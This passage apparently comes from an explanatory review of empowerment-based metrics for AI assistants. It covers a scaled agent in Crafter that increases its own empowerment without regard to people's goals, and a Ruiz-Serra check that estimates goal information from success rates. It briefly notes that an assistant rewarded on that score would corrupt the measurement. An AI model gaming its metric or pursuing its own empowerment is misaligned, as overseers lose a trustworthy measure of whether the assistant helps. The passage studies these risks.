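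In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham announced a follow-up paper on estimating their metrics in worlds too large for exact calculation, but it doesn't appear to have been published yet. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) maximize empowerment at a larger scale by training an agent to reach states from which it can carry out many skills. Their agent learned to build a house in the game Crafter. But the method increases the agent's own empowerment, and it counts skills regardless of whether they serve a person's goals.

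Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a simpler check for assistants already in use. It compares how often people achieve their goal with how often they would achieve it by chance, and converts the difference into a minimum amount of information about their goals. With four possible goals, a 90% success rate and one goal met per attempt on average, the minimum is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. An assistant that provided only irrelevant switches would score 0. The check requires records of what people were trying to do and whether they succeeded. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against using it as a training reward, because an assistant rewarded for its score would corrupt the measurement.
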